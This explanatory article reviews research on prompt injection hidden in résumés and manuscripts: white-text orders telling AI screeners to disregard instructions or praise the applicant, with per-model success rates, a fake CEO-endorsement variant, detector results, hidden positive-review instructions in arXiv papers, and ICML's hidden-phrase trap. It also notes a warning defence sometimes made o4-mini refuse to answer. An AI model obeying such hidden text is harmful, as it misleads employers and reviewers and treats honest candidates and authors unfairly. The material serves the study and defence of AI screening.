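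### Hidden text in résumés

In hiring, the judge assesses how well a candidate fits a job. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025) gives about a dozen examples from real résumés on Indeed, the job site where both authors work. The applicants told any AI reader to disregard its instructions or to call them an excellent candidate, and in every case they hid the order in very small white text.

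Akdemir and Levy don't estimate how common these résumés are. They came across the problem while deciding whether to use language models to match candidates to jobs, which Indeed had done with simpler methods. Some of these applicants may therefore have been writing for a language-model judge that Indeed wasn't yet using.

To find out whether such text could work, the researchers ran offline tests with ten orders and appeals modelled on the real ones. The judge gave each résumé a label from 0 (no evidence) to 4 for every requirement the employer had set. Each experiment compared about 485 labels with and without the added text, and an attack succeeded if it produced a statistically significant fall in the share of zeros. Over 24 combinations of prompt and output format, the success rates were:

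| Judge | Experiments in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.6% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.1% |

OpenAI's Guardrails uses the most vulnerable model by default, though for a different task. An order that also claimed the chief executive had already chosen the candidate succeeded in 47% of experiments, compared with 17% for a basic order.

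These rates are percentages of experiments, not of résumés, and an attack counted as a failure may still have had an effect. Akdemir and Levy adjusted their tests for the number of comparisons. If they adjusted for all 1,200 experiments, a fall in zeros from 34% to 24% would not have been significant.

Their best defense put the résumé in tags, with a warning before and after it that it contained an attack. None of the ten attacks then succeeded on GPT-4.1 mini. A warning didn't help Shieldstral, but Kanwat was testing forged tasks, while these attacks mostly relied on the judge obeying an order or believing a claim. The researchers gave the warning whether or not the résumé contained an attack. The warning sometimes made o4-mini refuse to answer, and they haven't yet measured its effect on the overall quality of the labels.

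### How common hidden text is

For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their software first looked for text that a program could extract but a person would hardly see, such as tiny text or text the same color as the page. GPT-5 then classified each hidden passage as an attempt at manipulation or an accident of formatting.

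| Source | Period | Résumés | Flagged | Flagged for an order to a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hireEZ's candidate-matching product | July 2024 to November 2025 | 83,277 | 993 (1.19%) | about 94 |
| Employers' applicant-tracking systems | July 2019 to December 2025 | 113,405 | 1,037 (0.91%) | about 45 |

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instructions. The applicants had hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. A judge can accept this false or concealed evidence without mistaking it for an instruction, so most of it isn't prompt injection in the sense used here. The last column, about 7 résumés in 10,000, is closer to that sense. Zhang and colleagues found no text of the kind that automated search produces.

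Applicants were also hiding keywords in résumés before language models screened them. In the applicant-tracking data, the share of résumés flagged was already between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when the usual target was keyword-matching software. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024, which the researchers attribute to publicity about prompt injection, and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Their abstract mentions only the increase. The share also fell in the candidate-matching data, but the estimated number of such résumés grew because more people applied.

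Zhang and colleagues' 1% is slightly too high to be the conservative lower bound they call it, because their manual checks found that only about 86% of the flagged résumés were real cases. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 0.9%. The number of missed cases is much less certain. They checked 100 résumés that neither this method nor a second one had flagged, and found no hidden text. That result is compatible with a true rate of around 3%, which would mean they missed more hidden text than they found.

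The researchers had no data on hiring outcomes and deliberately didn't test attacks on live systems, so their study doesn't show that hidden text got anyone an interview. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them cheated, but the advantage disappeared once many did.

Zhang and colleagues tested three existing injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two detectors found only 7 and 5 of the 100. The third found 87 but also flagged nearly every résumé without hidden text. The first two mainly look for instructions, which few of the hidden passages contained.

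In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), who work for the contract-review software company Ivo, found few documented injections in real contracts, so they planted their own. Eleven detectors raised false alarms on between 0% and 92% of 683 unaltered commercial contracts, and the detector with no false alarms missed almost every attack. Claude Opus 4.8, which they prompted to look for unauthorized instructions to the reviewer, raised no false alarms and gave every contract with such an instruction a higher score than its unaltered version. So a chat-model judge can be good at spotting injected text when asked to look for it, at least when nobody has designed the text to fool it.

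### Hidden text in scientific manuscripts

Some authors have hidden instructions in their papers for the models that reviewers use to assess them. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported on such manuscripts on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 manuscripts, one more than the newspaper had. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with major strengths and trivial weaknesses.

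Lin's searches of four other preprint archives found no hidden instructions, but searching could only find wording Lin thought to look for. An author could also hide an instruction in the version sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly. As Lin points out, 18 is a minimum and not a rate.

One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who let a model do their work. Lin doubts this defense because a trap would work without requesting praise. For example, an instruction to review a completely different paper would expose the reviewer without helping the author. The near-identical wording in many of the manuscripts suggests that authors copied the idea from one another, perhaps without thinking much about it. Conference organizers have since become stricter. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), the 2026 rules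 of the machine learning conference ICLR classify hidden instructions to models as research misconduct.

Neither the newspaper report nor Lin's search shows that any of these papers got a better review. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one of the real instructions. The model's review included weaknesses despite the instruction to leave them out, and it would have been positive even without the instruction. In Lin's tests, hidden text made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

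Controlled studies have found larger effects. Lin cites one in which injected text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised scores by 0.45 points, so authors can raise their scores without including any text addressed to the model.

### When the organizers hid the text

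The best evidence that hidden text changes real reviews comes from conference organizers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML, another machine learning conference, hid an instruction in every paper submitted in 2026. The instruction told any model reading the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organizers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion.

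They then searched the reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models and found the phrases in 795 of them, about 1% of all reviews. These came from 506 reviewers, and each one was checked by hand. ICML rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports objections to this kind of trap, although Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says that researchers overwhelmingly supported it.

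These 795 cases show that models followed hidden text in ordinary use and that reviewers submitted the result. They don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers used a model. In tests shortly before the deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. At 80%, the 795 reviews would correspond to about 1,000 written by giving the file to a model and pasting in its answer. The number would be higher if some reviewers edited the phrases out, which they could have known to do because word of the trap was public for almost the whole review period.

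The instruction was also easy to follow because it called for two harmless phrases and had no bearing on the paper's merit. A model that inserted them might still have ignored an instruction to raise the score.
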